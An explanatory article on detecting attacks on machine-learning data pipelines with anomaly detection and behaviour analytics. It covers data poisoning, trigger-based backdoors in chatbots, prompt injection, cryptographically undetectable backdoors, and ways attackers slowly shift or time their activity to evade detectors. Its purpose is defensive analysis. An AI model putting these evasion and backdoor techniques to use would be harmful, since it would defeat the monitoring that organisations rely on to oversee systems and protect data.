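# Using AI to detect attacks on data pipelines: user behaviour analytics, anomaly detection and their limits

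## What can go wrong in a data pipeline and what detectors look for

A data pipeline is the chain of steps that collects, cleans, labels, stores and delivers data to a model or to the people who use it. Machine-learning models derive their behaviour from data, so anyone who can alter the data can alter the model. People with access to the finished model can also try to trick it or use it for forbidden purposes. Organisations increasingly use machine learning to look for such attacks. The main technique is anomaly detection, in which software learns what normal data looks like and scores how far each new item or event departs from it. One branch, which vendors sell as user and entity behaviour analytics (UEBA), applies this technique to the activity of people, devices, service accounts (accounts that programs log in with) and software agents.

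### One record's way through the pipeline

Suppose a company is building an assistant that answers questions about medicines, and one of its millions of sources is a web page on how to store insulin.

The company probably did not choose the insulin page, since developers often start from a published list of web addresses and download whatever those addresses hold on the day. If the page's owner has let the domain lapse, a stranger can buy it and decide what the company receives. *AI Data Security* (2025), published by the US National Security Agency with the FBI and agencies in Britain, Australia and New Zealand, puts the cost of gaining effective control this way at roughly $1,000 for many datasets and $60 for one collection of captioned images. Sites that anyone can edit have a different weakness. Wikipedia publishes copies of itself at known times, and a malicious edit can land in a copy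 before volunteers undo it. The agencies cite an estimate that an attacker could poison as much as 6.5% of the encyclopedia this way. These figures come from 2023 research into what an attacker could do, not from actual attacks.

Next, programs strip out formatting, drop duplicates and filter the text for quality. False advice about insulin may pass if it reads like ordinary prose, and NSA acknowledges that edits which look valid to a human reviewer are harder to defend against. Once the page is in storage, the main danger is that insiders or intruders will overwrite it. A cryptographic hash, which is a short code computed from a file, exposes this tampering because it no longer matches if anyone alters the file. But a matching hash shows only that the page has not changed since the hash was computed, and nobody vouched for the original version of a page crawled from the open web.

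People then label the data. They might mark the insulin page as reliable, or rate the assistant's answers so that training can favour the better ones. The US standards institute, NIST (2025), lists this stage as a point of entry in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, noting that developers may get these examples and ratings from many outside contributors, any of whom could be hostile.

An attacker at the training stage may not need the insulin page. Companies commonly adapt a model that someone else built, and a hidden behaviour in that model can survive both the adaptation and further safety training.

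The page can affect a model again after training. Many assistants search a store of documents for the best matches to a question and pass them to the model with it, a technique called retrieval-augmented generation. A language model receives instructions and data through the same channel, as NIST points out, so it can treat a sentence in the page as a command.

Finally, customers use the assistant, and some of them are hostile. At every stage, employees and programs log in to move, edit and read the data, and an attacker can steal any of those accounts. Attackers can also use a pipeline to reach other systems, as in the July 2026 intrusion through the dataset pipeline of Hugging Face, a company that hosts models and datasets.

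### Poisoned data, manipulated inputs and misuse

Data poisoning means planting or altering training data so that the resulting model misbehaves. It can create a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when a trigger is present. In one example from NIST's taxonomy, a chatbot trained on poisoned data drops its restrictions whenever a user includes a particular phrase.

In an input manipulation attack, the attacker gives a trained model an input designed to make it err or violate its instructions, without changing the model itself. For example, small alterations to a stop sign can make a car's vision system read it as a speed limit sign. With language models, the usual forms are jailbreaks, which are requests worded to get past the model's restrictions, and prompt injections, which are instructions hidden in content the model reads, such as a command buried in the insulin page.

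Misuse is the use of a legitimate account or AI service for a forbidden purpose. For example, a subscriber might have a chatbot write scam messages, or a clerk might copy customer records to sell them.

These categories overlap. A jailbreak is a manipulated input, and its purpose is often misuse. NIST, which sorts attacks partly by the attacker's aim, has a separate class for attempts to get round an AI system's restrictions. For someone building a detector, the category matters less than where the attack leaves traces. Poisoned data sits in a dataset that the defender can inspect without time pressure, although it may be very hard to find in a large one. A manipulated input is a single request or document, and the detector has to judge it before the model acts on it. Misuse may show only across days of activity in which no single action broke a rule.

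### What AI changes for the attacker

AI could help attackers work faster, operate at greater volume and imitate normal behaviour better. Recent evidence is much stronger for speed and volume than for imitation.

The most direct source is NCSC's *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* (2026), a post of 24 November by three officials of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre. They had observed "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September, according to *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026). The attackers exploited familiar weaknesses using "agentic offensive frameworks", software that lets a language model carry out the steps of an attack by itself. Its developers wrote it for red teams, the specialists whom organisations hire to test their defences. The frameworks search faster and more exhaustively than people working without such tools, adjust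 at once after a failure, and cost little to run at scale.

In *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks*, Johnson (2026) reports an attack on a healthcare organisation in Argentina, described by Eric Loui of the security company CrowdStrike. The attacker named the target and asked an AI agent for a way in, without advising it how to look for one. The agent found and exploited a flaw within 90 minutes. CrowdStrike is tracking dozens of groups that delegate decisions to AI agents.

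The size of the rise is unclear. The NCSC's judgement rests on incidents that organisations reported, and more reporting would look much like more attacks. Three weeks earlier, when the agency launched its annual review, vendors were finding software flaws at a surging rate but experts had not yet seen a matching rise in exploitation, according to Martin (2026), in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*. The review, in NCSC's *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026), called it "highly likely" that AI would increase the speed, scale and efficiency of hostile actors. The incidents in the November post were mostly break-ins through internet-facing systems. Data pipelines run on such systems, so the rise matters for them, but it is not evidence that data poisoning has become more common.

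There is little evidence about imitation. For now the frameworks are noisy and easy to detect, though the NCSC officials warned that this may change if later ones "prioritise stealth". Attackers can already look normal without AI by logging in as somebody else. IBM's *What is user behavior analytics (UBA)?* cites the company's own threat index for the claim that abuse of valid accounts is the most common way into a network. IBM sells tools to counter this, so the ranking deserves some caution. An AI agent that paced its work to match the habits of a stolen account's owner would be harder to detect. Such an attack is plausible, but these reports do not show it happening.

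### Signatures and anomalies

The simplest way to detect an attack is to check for a match with a signature or a rule. A signature is a recorded feature of a known attack, such as a sequence of bytes in malware. A rule is a condition that an analyst writes, such as more than ten failed logins in a minute. Both give a yes-or-no result. Sadowski, Litan and colleagues (2018), in *Market Guide for User and Entity Behavior Analytics*, a report for the research firm Gartner, still saw a lot of value in these methods because they find known threats cheaply and in real time.

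Signatures can only detect attacks that somebody has seen before. Threat analysts told Johnson that intruders increasingly build new malware for each target, which makes it harder to identify a group by its tools. This should also make signatures less effective, since a signature written after one break-in may not match anything in the next.

Anomaly detection compares activity with a baseline, the learned record of what is normal for one user, entity or data source, and flags whatever departs from it. Because it needs no example of an attack, it can catch one that nobody has seen before. But strange activity is often harmless. Sadowski and colleagues point out that software that learns only from unlabelled activity can identify abnormal behaviour but cannot determine whether it is bad, so an analyst has to interpret every result. Some products reduce this problem by feeding analysts' verdicts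 back into the model, or by training on labelled examples of good and bad behaviour, which brings back part of the dependence on known attacks.

The Gartner analysts also warned that developers and administrators work so irregularly that a baseline predicts their behaviour poorly. They added that a person who was already stealing data while the software learned the baseline will still look normal afterwards.

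Training data poses a similar difficulty. NSA advises developers to run anomaly detection on their data before training and remove suspicious points. But data also changes for innocent reasons, which engineers call drift. For example, a supplier may switch from miles to kilometres, or a merger may give staff new patterns of access that a security model wrongly flags as an attack. The agencies' rule of thumb is that slow change is probably drift, while abrupt change is more likely to be an attack. This is a reasonable first guess, but a patient attacker could avoid suspicion by changing the data slowly.

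### From Denning's model to UEBA

Dorothy Denning, then at SRI International, set out the idea of modelling normal behaviour in *An Intrusion-Detection Model* (1987). Her premise was that people who exploit a system's weaknesses will use the system abnormally. The software keeps a profile of each user's past behaviour, compares the audit record of each new action with that profile, reports an anomaly if the two disagree, and updates the profile as behaviour changes. The scheme does not depend on the type of computer, the particular weakness or the kind of intrusion, and many later systems built on it. Hand-written rules stayed in use alongside it. By 1990, Los Alamos National Laboratory was automatically monitoring its main network with an expert system, which applies rules taken from human specialists.

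Denning's approach became a distinct product category in the mid-2010s. Gartner published its first guide to "user behavior analytics" in August 2014, according to Veriato's *User Behavior Analytics*, a vendor's blog post. These early products monitored people, and in 2015 Gartner added "entity" to the term to cover servers, routers and other devices, according to IBM's *What is user and entity behavior analytics (UEBA)?*. Gartner's customers asked about user behaviour analytics nearly ten times as often that year, though the market was still worth less than $50 million. Both figures come from a vendor's press release, VentureBeat's *Insider Threat Identified as a Use Case for Behavior Analytics*.

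By 2018 Sadowski and colleagues expected the stand-alone market for user behaviour analytics to disappear by 2021 as other security products absorbed the technique. They also reported that buyers found deployment slower and more laborious than vendors had promised, and they told customers to allow at least 30 days for a trial so that the software could learn a baseline.

### Measuring a detector

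An anomaly detector gives each item or event a score for how far it departs from normal. Many UEBA products convert this into a risk score from 0 to 100. Someone then chooses a threshold, the score above which the software raises an alert. The counts below are invented and describe one day on which a company's systems recorded 10,010 login sessions, 10 of them by attackers.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
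|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks | 8 | 2 | 10 |
| Harmless sessions | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |
| Total | 108 | 9,902 | 10,010 |

Recall, the share of real attacks that the detector flags, is 8 ÷ 10, or 80%. The false-positive rate, the share of harmless sessions that it flags, is 100 ÷ 10,000, or 1%. Precision, the share of flagged sessions that are real attacks, is only 8 ÷ 108, or about 7%, because attacks are so rare. Overall accuracy, the share of all sessions that the detector classifies correctly, is close to useless here because software that never raised an alert would score 99.9%.

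An analyst who spends ten minutes on each false alarm would need almost 17 hours to get through that day's 100. Every security team has an alert budget, the number of false alarms its analysts have time to examine each day. If the budget is 50, this team has to raise the threshold. Suppose the higher threshold flags 40 harmless sessions and 5 attacks. The false-positive rate falls to 0.4% and precision rises to 11%, but recall drops to 50%, so the team misses three attacks it would have caught at the lower threshold. The team can also add a triage stage, in which a person or a program decides which alerts to close and which to send to an analyst. This saves analysts time, but it helps only if triage does not close the alerts for real attacks.

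The 2 in the top row, the number of missed attacks, is the hardest figure to obtain in practice. Researchers who plant the attacks in an experiment know how many the detector missed. A company monitoring its own network can usually count its false alarms and calculate precision, but it learns of a missed attack only when something else exposes it, so it can rarely calculate recall.

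## Theory: why rare attacks and adapting attackers limit every detector

### The arithmetic of rare attacks

Suppose a company's software scores each employee's activity once a day, and attackers are behind 2 of 10,000 of these user-days. With a recall of 95% and a false-positive rate of 1%, the software flags on average 1.9 of the 2 malicious user-days and about 100 of the 9,998 harmless ones. Precision is therefore 1.9 ÷ 101.9, or about 1.9%, and analysts have to open more than 50 alerts for each malicious user-day they find.

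Bayes' rule, a theorem of probability for judging how likely a cause is after seeing a sign of it, gives the general formula:

precision = (recall × base rate) ÷ (recall × base rate + false-positive rate × (1 − base rate))

The base rate is the share of all user-days that are malicious, here 0.02%. The rule is easier to use with odds. Before any alert, the odds that a given user-day is malicious are 2 to 9,998, or about 1 to 5,000. An alert multiplies those odds by 95, the ratio of recall to false-positive rate. That is strong evidence by most standards, but it only raises the odds to about 1 to 53.

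For half of the alerts to be real, the software can raise only one false alarm for each true one. That allows 1.9 false alarms across 9,998 harmless user-days, a false-positive rate of about 0.02%. The figures below keep recall fixed at 95%.

| False-positive rate | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 100 | 1.9% |
| 0.1% | 10 | 16% |
| 0.02% | 2 | 49% |
| 0.002% | 0.2 | 90% |

Better recall barely improves precision. A detector that caught both attacks but still flagged 1% of harmless user-days would have a precision of 2.0%. Sorting the alerts by risk score doesn't solve this either, because reading only the top 20 amounts to raising the threshold.

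Axelsson (1999), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, applied this argument to computer security. The fallacy is the common error of ignoring the base rate when judging a test result. In Axelsson's medical example, a test is 99% accurate and one person in 10,000 has the disease. Someone who tests positive has only about a 1% chance of being ill.

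Axelsson then imagined a small office network that writes a million log records a day and suffers two intrusions, each leaving traces in ten records, so 20 of the million records are malicious. If a detector caught all 20 and had a false-positive rate of 1 in 100,000, two-thirds of its alarms would be real. At 70% recall with the same false-positive rate, the share would fall to 58%. Axelsson doubted that any system could achieve a false-positive rate that low and still catch even half of the intrusions. At 100 false alarms a day, about 2% of alarms would be real, and Axelsson thought the person on duty would soon stop looking at them.

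Axelsson acknowledged that the inputs were assumptions, and they depend on the unit of counting. At a false-positive rate of 1 in 100,000, a detector that judges each record separately raises ten false alarms a day on this network, while one that judges records in groups of ten, as Axelsson assumed, raises one. A vendor's false-positive rate is therefore of little use to a buyer who doesn't know what the vendor counted. But the conclusion holds under fairly large changes in the inputs. If attacks on the 10,000 user-days rose tenfold, from 2 to 20, precision at a 1% false-positive rate would reach only 16%. Axelsson expected the problem to get worse, because faster computers would produce more log data and attacks would probably grow more slowly.

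### Unusual does not mean malicious

More accurate models of normal behaviour would reduce the base-rate problem, but Robin Sommer and Vern Paxson argued in *Outside the Closed World* (2010) that better models would not be enough. The paper examined why operators of real networks so rarely used anomaly detection despite years of promising research.

Part of their answer was that machine learning is better at recognising things similar to its training examples than at finding things unlike them. A spam filter learns from many examples of both spam and ordinary mail. An anomaly detector usually has examples of normal activity only, and it has to assume that they cover everything normal, which is the "closed world" of the title. Network traffic is so varied that new but harmless activity appears all the time.

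They also described a gap that Gartner's analysts later pointed out, between spotting abnormal behaviour and knowing whether it is bad. Better modelling does not close this gap. Suppose an accountant downloads ten times the usual number of files because the auditors are coming. A detector with a more accurate baseline would flag this with more confidence, but the operator still would not know whether somebody was stealing the files. Mistakes also have far worse consequences here than they do for, say, a shop that recommends the wrong book.

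Sommer and Paxson recommended narrowing the task to a particular kind of attack and working out in advance why the chosen measurements should reveal it. Bayes' rule shows why narrowing can help. Suppose that one of the 2 malicious user-days falls among 500 user-days of staff who have just resigned. If the company applies the same software to those 500 alone, it can expect 0.95 true alerts and 5 false ones, a precision of 16%, but it will no longer be looking for the other attack.

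Combining signals can help even more. Suppose the company raises an alert only when two signals agree, such as an unusual volume of downloads and a login from an unfamiliar device, and that each signal alone has 95% recall and a 1% false-positive rate. If the two err independently, about one harmless user-day in 10,000 trips both. Precision rises to 64%, and recall falls only to 90%. But independence is a strong assumption. An accountant who travels to another office for the audit will trip both signals for the same innocent reason. If half of the false alarms from one signal also trip the other, about 50 harmless user-days in 10,000 trip both, and precision falls back to about 3.5%. A second AI model would be less useful for the same reason if it failed on the same cases as the first.

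### Detecting altered inputs is nearly as hard as classifying them

These calculations treat recall as fixed, but an adaptive attacker, who knows or probes the defence and changes the attack to suit, can lower recall after the company has measured it. The theory of how far this can go is most developed for adversarial examples, which are slightly altered inputs like the doctored stop sign. Researchers have found it very hard to build classifiers that resist these inputs, so many tried the seemingly easier task of adding a detector to reject them. Tramèr (2021), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, proved a close link between the two tasks.

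The proof measures the distance between two images, for example by the differences between their pixels, and assumes that an attacker can alter an image by a distance of at most ε. A detector is robust on an image if it labels the original correctly and either correctly labels or rejects every altered version within distance ε. A robust classifier must label the original and every altered version correctly, and cannot reject any. Tramèr showed that anyone with a detector robust at distance ε can use it to build a classifier robust at distance ε/2.

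The classifier receives an image that an attacker may have altered by up to ε/2 and runs the detector on it. If the detector returns a label, the classifier returns the same label. If the detector rejects the image, the classifier searches all images within ε/2 of it for one that the detector accepts, and returns the detector's label for that image. The search always succeeds because the unaltered original lies within that distance and the detector accepts it. Any image it finds is at most ε/2 + ε/2 = ε from the original, so the detector must label it correctly. Similarly, an error-correcting code that can detect a certain number of errors can correct half as many.

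For a neural network, the search requires solving an optimisation problem that nobody knows how to solve in reasonable time. So the theorem does not turn a good detector into a usable classifier, and good detectors could exist even if practical robust classifiers do not.

The theorem supports Tramèr's scepticism about detectors only if unlimited computing power at the moment of classification would not help much. There is some evidence that it wouldn't, because classifiers seem to lack robustness for want of data rather than computing power. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, training can already make a classifier resist every tested attack on the photographs it trained on, but it remains vulnerable on new ones. Tramèr's construction uses no data beyond what the detector used, so a highly robust detector would imply a breakthrough in learning robustly from limited data. Tramèr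 therefore thinks people should find such a detector as surprising as the breakthrough, but presents this part of the argument as a judgement about the state of the field.

Tramèr used the theorem to check 14 published detectors. For 12 of them, the claimed results implied a classifier far more robust than the best known at the time. One 2019 detector was reported to withstand attacks at distance 2.9 on 75% of CIFAR-10 photographs. That implies a classifier that withstands attacks at distance 1.45 on 75% of the photographs, but the best existing classifier managed only 30%. Most of the 14 papers had tested their detectors only against fixed attacks, and other researchers later broke several of these defences with stronger ones. Systems with mathematically certified robustness cannot overstate their results in this way, and their results fit the theorem closely. The best certified classifier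 withstood attacks on 39% of photographs at one distance, and a certified detector withstood them on 37% at twice that distance.

For this kind of attack, then, a detector seems to roughly double the size of alteration that a system can withstand. But the theorem applies only if the measure of distance obeys the triangle inequality (going from A to C directly is never longer than going through B), and Tramèr notes that the usual measure for a sticker placed on an object does not. Someone who writes a jailbreak or a prompt injection also does not have to stay close to a harmless original, so the theorem does not directly establish how well one language model can spot manipulated text meant for another.

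### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

A company may also worry about the model itself, particularly if somebody else trained it. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a bank that pays an outside firm to train a model for approving loans. The bank tests the model on past applications and finds it accurate. But the firm has kept a secret key, which it can use to work out how to change the last few digits of the amount requested so that the model approves any application. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, the bank sometimes could not discover this by testing.

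One version of the backdoor works for any model. It relies on digital signatures, codes that only the holder of a secret key can produce but that anyone can check. The dishonest trainer adds a signature check that runs alongside the model and treats part of each input as a message and part as its signature. If the signature is valid, the check overrides the model's output. A tester without the key cannot feasibly produce a valid signature, so however many inputs they try, they will not find one on which the backdoored model and the honest model differ.

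This proof assumes only that one-way functions exist, meaning functions that are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. Much of cryptography needs the same assumption, which nobody has proved. The guarantee covers only a tester who submits inputs and reads outputs. The construction is not designed to hide the signature check from someone who examines the model's internals.

The paper's other result does hold against an inspector who has the complete model and all the training data, but only for much simpler models with a single hidden layer, whose weights the trainer draws at random and never adjusts. The dishonest trainer runs the prescribed algorithm on the prescribed data and tampers only with the random numbers, which follow a secret pattern. Telling them from honest random numbers would require solving problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) that cryptographers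 believe to be intractable and use as a basis for encryption meant to withstand quantum computers. A similar construction for another type of single-layer network relies on the assumed difficulty of a different problem. Large modern networks have many layers, and training adjusts their weights repeatedly. Goldwasser and colleagues call their construction a proof of concept and leave open whether such a backdoor could survive such training.

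The attacker in these proofs controls the training. Someone who can only add a few pages to the training data is far weaker, and the paper suggests that poisoned data would probably leave statistical traces that existing methods can detect. The theorems therefore give no reason to think that poisoned data is undetectable, and testing detectors on poisoned datasets is a better way to settle that question. The theorems matter more when an organisation adapts a model from an outside supplier, as is common. Retraining such a model may not help, since the paper also proves that anyone can rebuild a neural network so that the standard training method leaves it unchanged, while keeping its outputs identical and its size similar.

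Some defences reduce the danger without detecting anything. The bank could supply the random numbers and demand a cryptographic proof that the firm followed the agreed procedure. This would require considerably more computation from the firm than honest training alone, and it is much harder to arrange if the bank is also paying the firm to design the procedure. The bank could also add random noise to each application several times and average the model's answers, which cancels any trigger much smaller than the noise. But a firm that knew how much noise to expect could use a larger trigger, and adding more noise makes the model less accurate for everyone.

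### Teaching the detector that an attack is normal

An anomaly detector is itself a model trained on data, so attackers can poison it too. Its baseline has to keep learning as normal behaviour drifts, so they keep getting chances to do this. An attacker can do something slightly odd, wait for the baseline to absorb it, and then do something slightly odder.

Kloft and Laskov (2010), in *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection*, calculated how much effort this takes the attacker for one simple and widely used detector. The software represents each event, such as a request to a web server, as a point in a space of many dimensions. It takes the average of its *n* training points as the centre of normal activity and flags any new point more than a distance *r* from that centre. Each point it accepts shifts the centre a little. Kloft and Laskov assumed that the attacker knows the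 method and the training data, and can add data but not change existing data. The attacker's best strategy is to place every new point exactly on the edge of the normal zone, in the direction of the planned attack.

How far the centre moves depends mainly on the detector's memory. Write *D* for the distance moved, measured in multiples of *r*, and *i* for the number of points the attacker has added. If the detector remembers everything, then

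D ≤ ln(1 + i/n)

because each new point counts for less as the data piles up. If the detector keeps only a fixed number of points and drops old ones to make room, the centre moves at a steady rate:

D = i/n

With 1,000 training points, an attacker must add at least 147,000 points to move the centre by five radii if the detector keeps all its data, and at least 5,000 if it drops an old point for each new one. Forgetting old data lets a detector follow legitimate change, but also makes it easier to mislead. Kloft and Laskov tried several rules for choosing which point to drop. The centre moved steadily even when they dropped the existing point most similar to the new one, which preserves variety in the data.

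The result changes completely if the attacker supplies only part of the new data, because harmless points keep pulling the centre back. If the attacker's share is ν, the expected shift never exceeds

ν ÷ (1 − ν)

no matter how long the attack lasts. A share of 5% can move the centre by about 0.05 radii and a share of 50% by one radius. This assumes that harmless activity stays centred where it began and that the detector goes on accepting all of it. Kloft and Laskov then replaced the second assumption with a safeguard, in which the detector stops learning if its false-positive rate rises above a set limit. With a limit of 0.5%, the ceiling for an attacker with a 5% share rises only from 0.053 to 0.058 radii.

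The researchers checked the formulas on 2,950 harmless web requests recorded at a German research institute and 20 types of attack. The attacks lay only 0.06 to 0.18 radii outside the normal zone, so the attacker had to move the zone only a short distance. An attacker in full control of the new data never had to replace more than 35% of the training points. An attacker with partial control needed between 5.5% and 15.2% of the traffic, depending on the attack. For the attack with a predicted threshold of 15.2%, simulated attempts failed when the attacker controlled 14% of the traffic and succeeded at 16%.

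Supplying 5% of the traffic to a busy public website would be expensive and conspicuous. The formula is much less reassuring for user behaviour analytics, which often keeps a separate baseline for each person. A thief might generate half of the activity on a stolen account. For a dishonest employee, who generates all of the activity on their own account, ν is 1 and there is no ceiling.

*Evading Anomaly Detection through Variance Injection Attacks on PCA* (Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues, 2008) tested gradual contamination on a more elaborate detector, using traffic data from Abilene, a US backbone network with 12 hubs. The detector used principal component analysis (PCA) to find the few patterns that account for most of the variation in traffic, and it treated whatever those patterns failed to explain as anomalous. The simulated attacker controls one hub and plans to flood part of the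 network. During the week before the flood, the attacker adds junk traffic of widely varying volume along the same route. Because PCA fits its patterns to the largest variations in the data, the detector learns to treat surges on that route as normal.

On clean data, the detector missed 4% of floods. Junk traffic that raised the volume on the poisoned route by an average of 4% doubled the miss rate, and a 10% increase raised it to 24%. Gradual poisoning was more effective still. An attacker who raised the volume by 5% each week for three weeks had a 50% chance of escaping detection. An attack this gradual would look like drift under the NSA's rule of thumb. In follow-up work, Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues (2009) developed a defence for the detector, described in *Antidote*.

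*Robustness of Anomaly Detection Models for Industrial Control Systems* (Ozbek, Ojo and colleagues, 2026) tested a blunter kind of contamination. The researchers trained 11 detectors on sensor readings from SWaT, a water-treatment testbed. The detectors were supposed to learn from normal operation only, but the researchers contaminated the training data with readings taken during attacks, chosen either at random or for their closeness to the average normal reading. In a separate condition, they added noise to normal readings. The contamination ranged from 1% to 10% of the clean training data, and the test data stayed clean. They measured performance by the F1 score, which is close to 1 only if precision and recall are both high.

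Some of the best detectors scored far lower with 1% random attack readings in the training data, the smallest amount tested. A detector that measures the distance to the nearest training examples fell from 0.85 to 0.34, and two others that rely on nearby examples fell from about 0.88 to 0.40 and 0.31. These detectors are vulnerable because a few attack readings in the training data give the next similar attack close neighbours, which makes it look normal. The detector with the highest score on clean data, a neural network that reads sequences, fell from 0.88 to 0.44. Methods that summarise the data as a whole lost much less. PCA started at 0.81 and never lost more than 0.05, and isolation forest lost nothing, though it started at only 0.73. Added noise did little harm to any detector at the strength tested.

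PCA did well here after failing on Abilene, probably because Rubinstein and colleagues designed their junk traffic to exploit the way PCA works, while Ozbek and colleagues used the same contaminated data for every detector and did not optimise it against any of them. Their contamination resembles careless record-keeping more than a skilled attack, so a detector that passed their test could still fail against an adaptive attacker. They also set each detector's threshold with clean, labelled examples of attacks, which many companies would not have.

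Attacks were also common in this data, at 12% of readings. The average scores for PCA before contamination imply that it caught 69% of attack readings with a false-positive rate of roughly 0.14%, so nearly all of its alerts were real. If only 2 in 10,000 readings came from attacks, the same rates would mean that about 9% of its alerts were real.

### What is impossible and what is only expensive

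Bayes' rule applies to every detector. If one user-day in 5,000 is malicious, a system with a false-positive rate above 0.02% will raise more false alerts than correct ones. The rule does not prevent a system from achieving a lower rate, but the system would need information that distinguishes a thief from an accountant preparing for an audit, such as the contents of the files or an explanation from the accountant's manager. Gathering that information costs money and often reduces staff privacy.

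The backdoor theorems set a firmer limit. If the cryptographic assumptions hold, no efficient procedure that only tries out inputs can reliably certify that a model from an untrusted trainer has no backdoor. A buyer who needs that assurance has to get it by controlling the training. Tests can still find backdoors that an attacker planted less carefully, so a clean result is some evidence that a model has no backdoor, but not proof.

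Tramèr's theorem is a reason to distrust claims of easy success, especially from researchers who tested only attacks that ignored the detector. It does not show that robust detection is impossible. People easily recognise a slightly altered photograph, so robust classification and robust detection are presumably both possible.

An attacker who poisons the baseline but supplies a small enough share of its data cannot shift the simple detector past a fixed point, even with unlimited time, as long as normal activity doesn't change. A company can therefore limit how much any one account or source contributes to a shared baseline. The detector would then adapt more slowly to accounts whose work has changed for honest reasons, and would raise more false alarms about them in the meantime.

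## Experiments on detecting insiders and stolen accounts

User and entity behaviour analytics is mainly used to detect employees who misuse their own access and outsiders who log in with a stolen account. Either can copy or alter training data without exploiting a software flaw. Companies almost never publish records of staff activity, so researchers mostly test detectors on simulated office activity. The results depend heavily on how the simulation works and on what the researchers count.

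### From logs to an alert

The software first has to work out who did what. One employee may appear as a username in the login records, an address in the email logs and a badge number at the door, which the software joins into a single identity. Mistakes at this step affect every later one. If the software attributes half of an accountant's file reads to a colleague, both will have a false baseline.

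It then builds a baseline for each person. A simple one stores the average of each daily count and its standard deviation, which measures how much the count usually varies. Suppose the accountant normally reads 40 files a day, with a standard deviation of 10, and today reads 85. The z-score is the distance from the average in standard deviations:

z = (85 − 40) ÷ 10 = 4.5

If daily counts followed a bell curve, a value this high would occur on about 3 days in a million. Real counts don't follow one, because people have quiet weeks and then deadlines, so high z-scores are much more common than this.

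Baselines also have to keep up with changes in people's work. *A Hybrid Insider Threat Detection Framework Combining Multi-Agent Simulation, Layered SIEM Correlation* (Kausar, Muallem and colleagues, 2026) uses a rolling average in which the latest observation counts for 8% and everything before it for 92%. (SIEM, or security information and event management, is software that collects an organisation's logs in one place.) This average gives old data less and less weight, the property that let attackers steadily shift the simple detector that Kloft and Laskov studied.

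The software also compares people with a peer group, usually colleagues in the same job. If the auditors are coming and the rest of the finance team read an average of 80 files each today, with a standard deviation of 15, the accountant's z-score against the team is only 0.3. But job titles only roughly show who works with whom. Uppuluri, Noushad and Kumar (2026), in *A Consensus-Bayesian Framework for Detecting Malicious Activity in Enterprise Directory Access Graphs*, work from the folders that people share, and use Bayes' rule to raise the probability of an attack when behaviour within a group diverges. They have tested this only on synthetic data. Their rule for carrying the probability forward also has a flaw, since a single step in which divergence does not grow sets the probability to zero permanently.

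A z-score handles one count at a time, but some attacks look odd only in combination. Neither 60 file reads nor a login at 11 p.m. may be rare in an office, while the two together are. An isolation forest can handle many measurements at once. The algorithm takes a random sample of user-days and splits it in two at a random value of a random measurement. It keeps splitting the parts until the days stand alone, and repeats the process to grow perhaps a hundred such trees. Unusual days tend to end up alone after only a few splits. The score is

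s = 2^(−h/c)

where *h* is the average number of splits it takes to isolate the day, and *c* is the average one would expect for a sample of that size. A day that takes the expected number of splits scores 0.5, and the score approaches 1 as a day becomes easier to isolate. For samples of 256 days, *c* is about 10.2, so a day that stands alone after four splits scores 0.76.

Both methods ignore the order of events unless someone builds it into the measurements. A sequence model learns to predict each event from the ones before it, much as a language model predicts the next word, and it gives a high score to a day that it predicts badly. Angdembay (2026), in *How Reliable Are Explanations of Language Models That Detect Insider Threats?*, writes out each user-day as text and scores it by

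s = −(1/T) × Σ log p(token t | all earlier tokens)

where a token is a short piece of text and *T* is the number of tokens scored. A token to which the model gave a probability of 50% adds 0.7 to the sum, and one to which it gave 1% adds 4.6.

The software must then combine its signals into one risk score. Kausar and colleagues add them up with weights. Another method, called noisy-OR, treats each weight as the chance that a signal on its own points to an attack, and calculates the chance that at least one of them does. Suppose the accountant logs in from an unfamiliar device (weight 0.3), works in the middle of the night (0.4) and reads those 85 files (0.5). With these invented weights,

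risk = 1 − (1 − 0.3) × (1 − 0.4) × (1 − 0.5) = 1 − 0.21 = 0.79

If the threshold is 0.7, the software raises an alert. The result can never exceed 1, whereas a sum could. The formula assumes that the signals are independent, but an audit could trigger all three at once.

Risk also has to decay, or almost everyone would eventually cross the threshold. After one half-life, which the company might set at a week, the 0.79 falls to 0.395. A patient thief can exploit this by spacing out their actions. If the same three signals arrived one half-life apart, in the order given above, the risk would peak at about 0.62 and trigger no alert. A longer half-life would catch this thief, but it would also make innocent people's unusual behaviour count against them for longer.

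Some systems require more than a high score to confirm an alert. The one built by Kausar and colleagues requires at least two kinds of evidence. They compared versions of it in a simulated office with 42 staff, eight of them malicious. Adding this requirement and some related filters cut false confirmed alerts from 49 per run to 0.2, but the share of insiders caught fell from 100% to 84%, and the average time to confirm an attack more than tripled. The researchers designed both the insiders and the detector, so these figures probably overstate how well the system works. Using another simulated company, Flynt (2026) found in *OrgForge-IT* that a rule requiring two signals can never catch a careless employee whose only mistake is to paste a password into a code change.

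The threshold in Kausar and colleagues' system also varies by user. It is higher for administrators than for ordinary staff, and it rises slightly after each false alert about a user. Both adjustments should reduce false alarms, but an administrator's account is among the most useful to steal, and an insider could raise their own threshold by provoking a few harmless alerts before doing anything serious.

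### The CERT datasets

Most of the published tests use datasets from the CERT Division of Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute. Each release simulates one company's logs of logins, files, web browsing, email and removable drives. *Insight-LLM* (2025) reports the sizes of the two releases it used. Release 4.2 has 1,000 employees and 32.8 million recorded activities between January 2010 and June 2011. Of these activities, 7,316 (about 1 in 4,500) are malicious acts by 70 insiders. Release 5.2 has 2,000 employees, 79.9 million activities and 99 malicious insiders.

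The insiders in release 5.2 follow only four scripts, according to *LLMs for Zero-Shot Threat Detection via Structured Risk Indicators* (Alghamdi, Layeghy and Portmann, 2026): one leak, two kinds of intellectual property theft and one act of sabotage. A detector that catches most of the 99 insiders has therefore caught many examples of the same four types of behaviour. Release 6.2 has only five insiders, so one unusual culprit can change a result.

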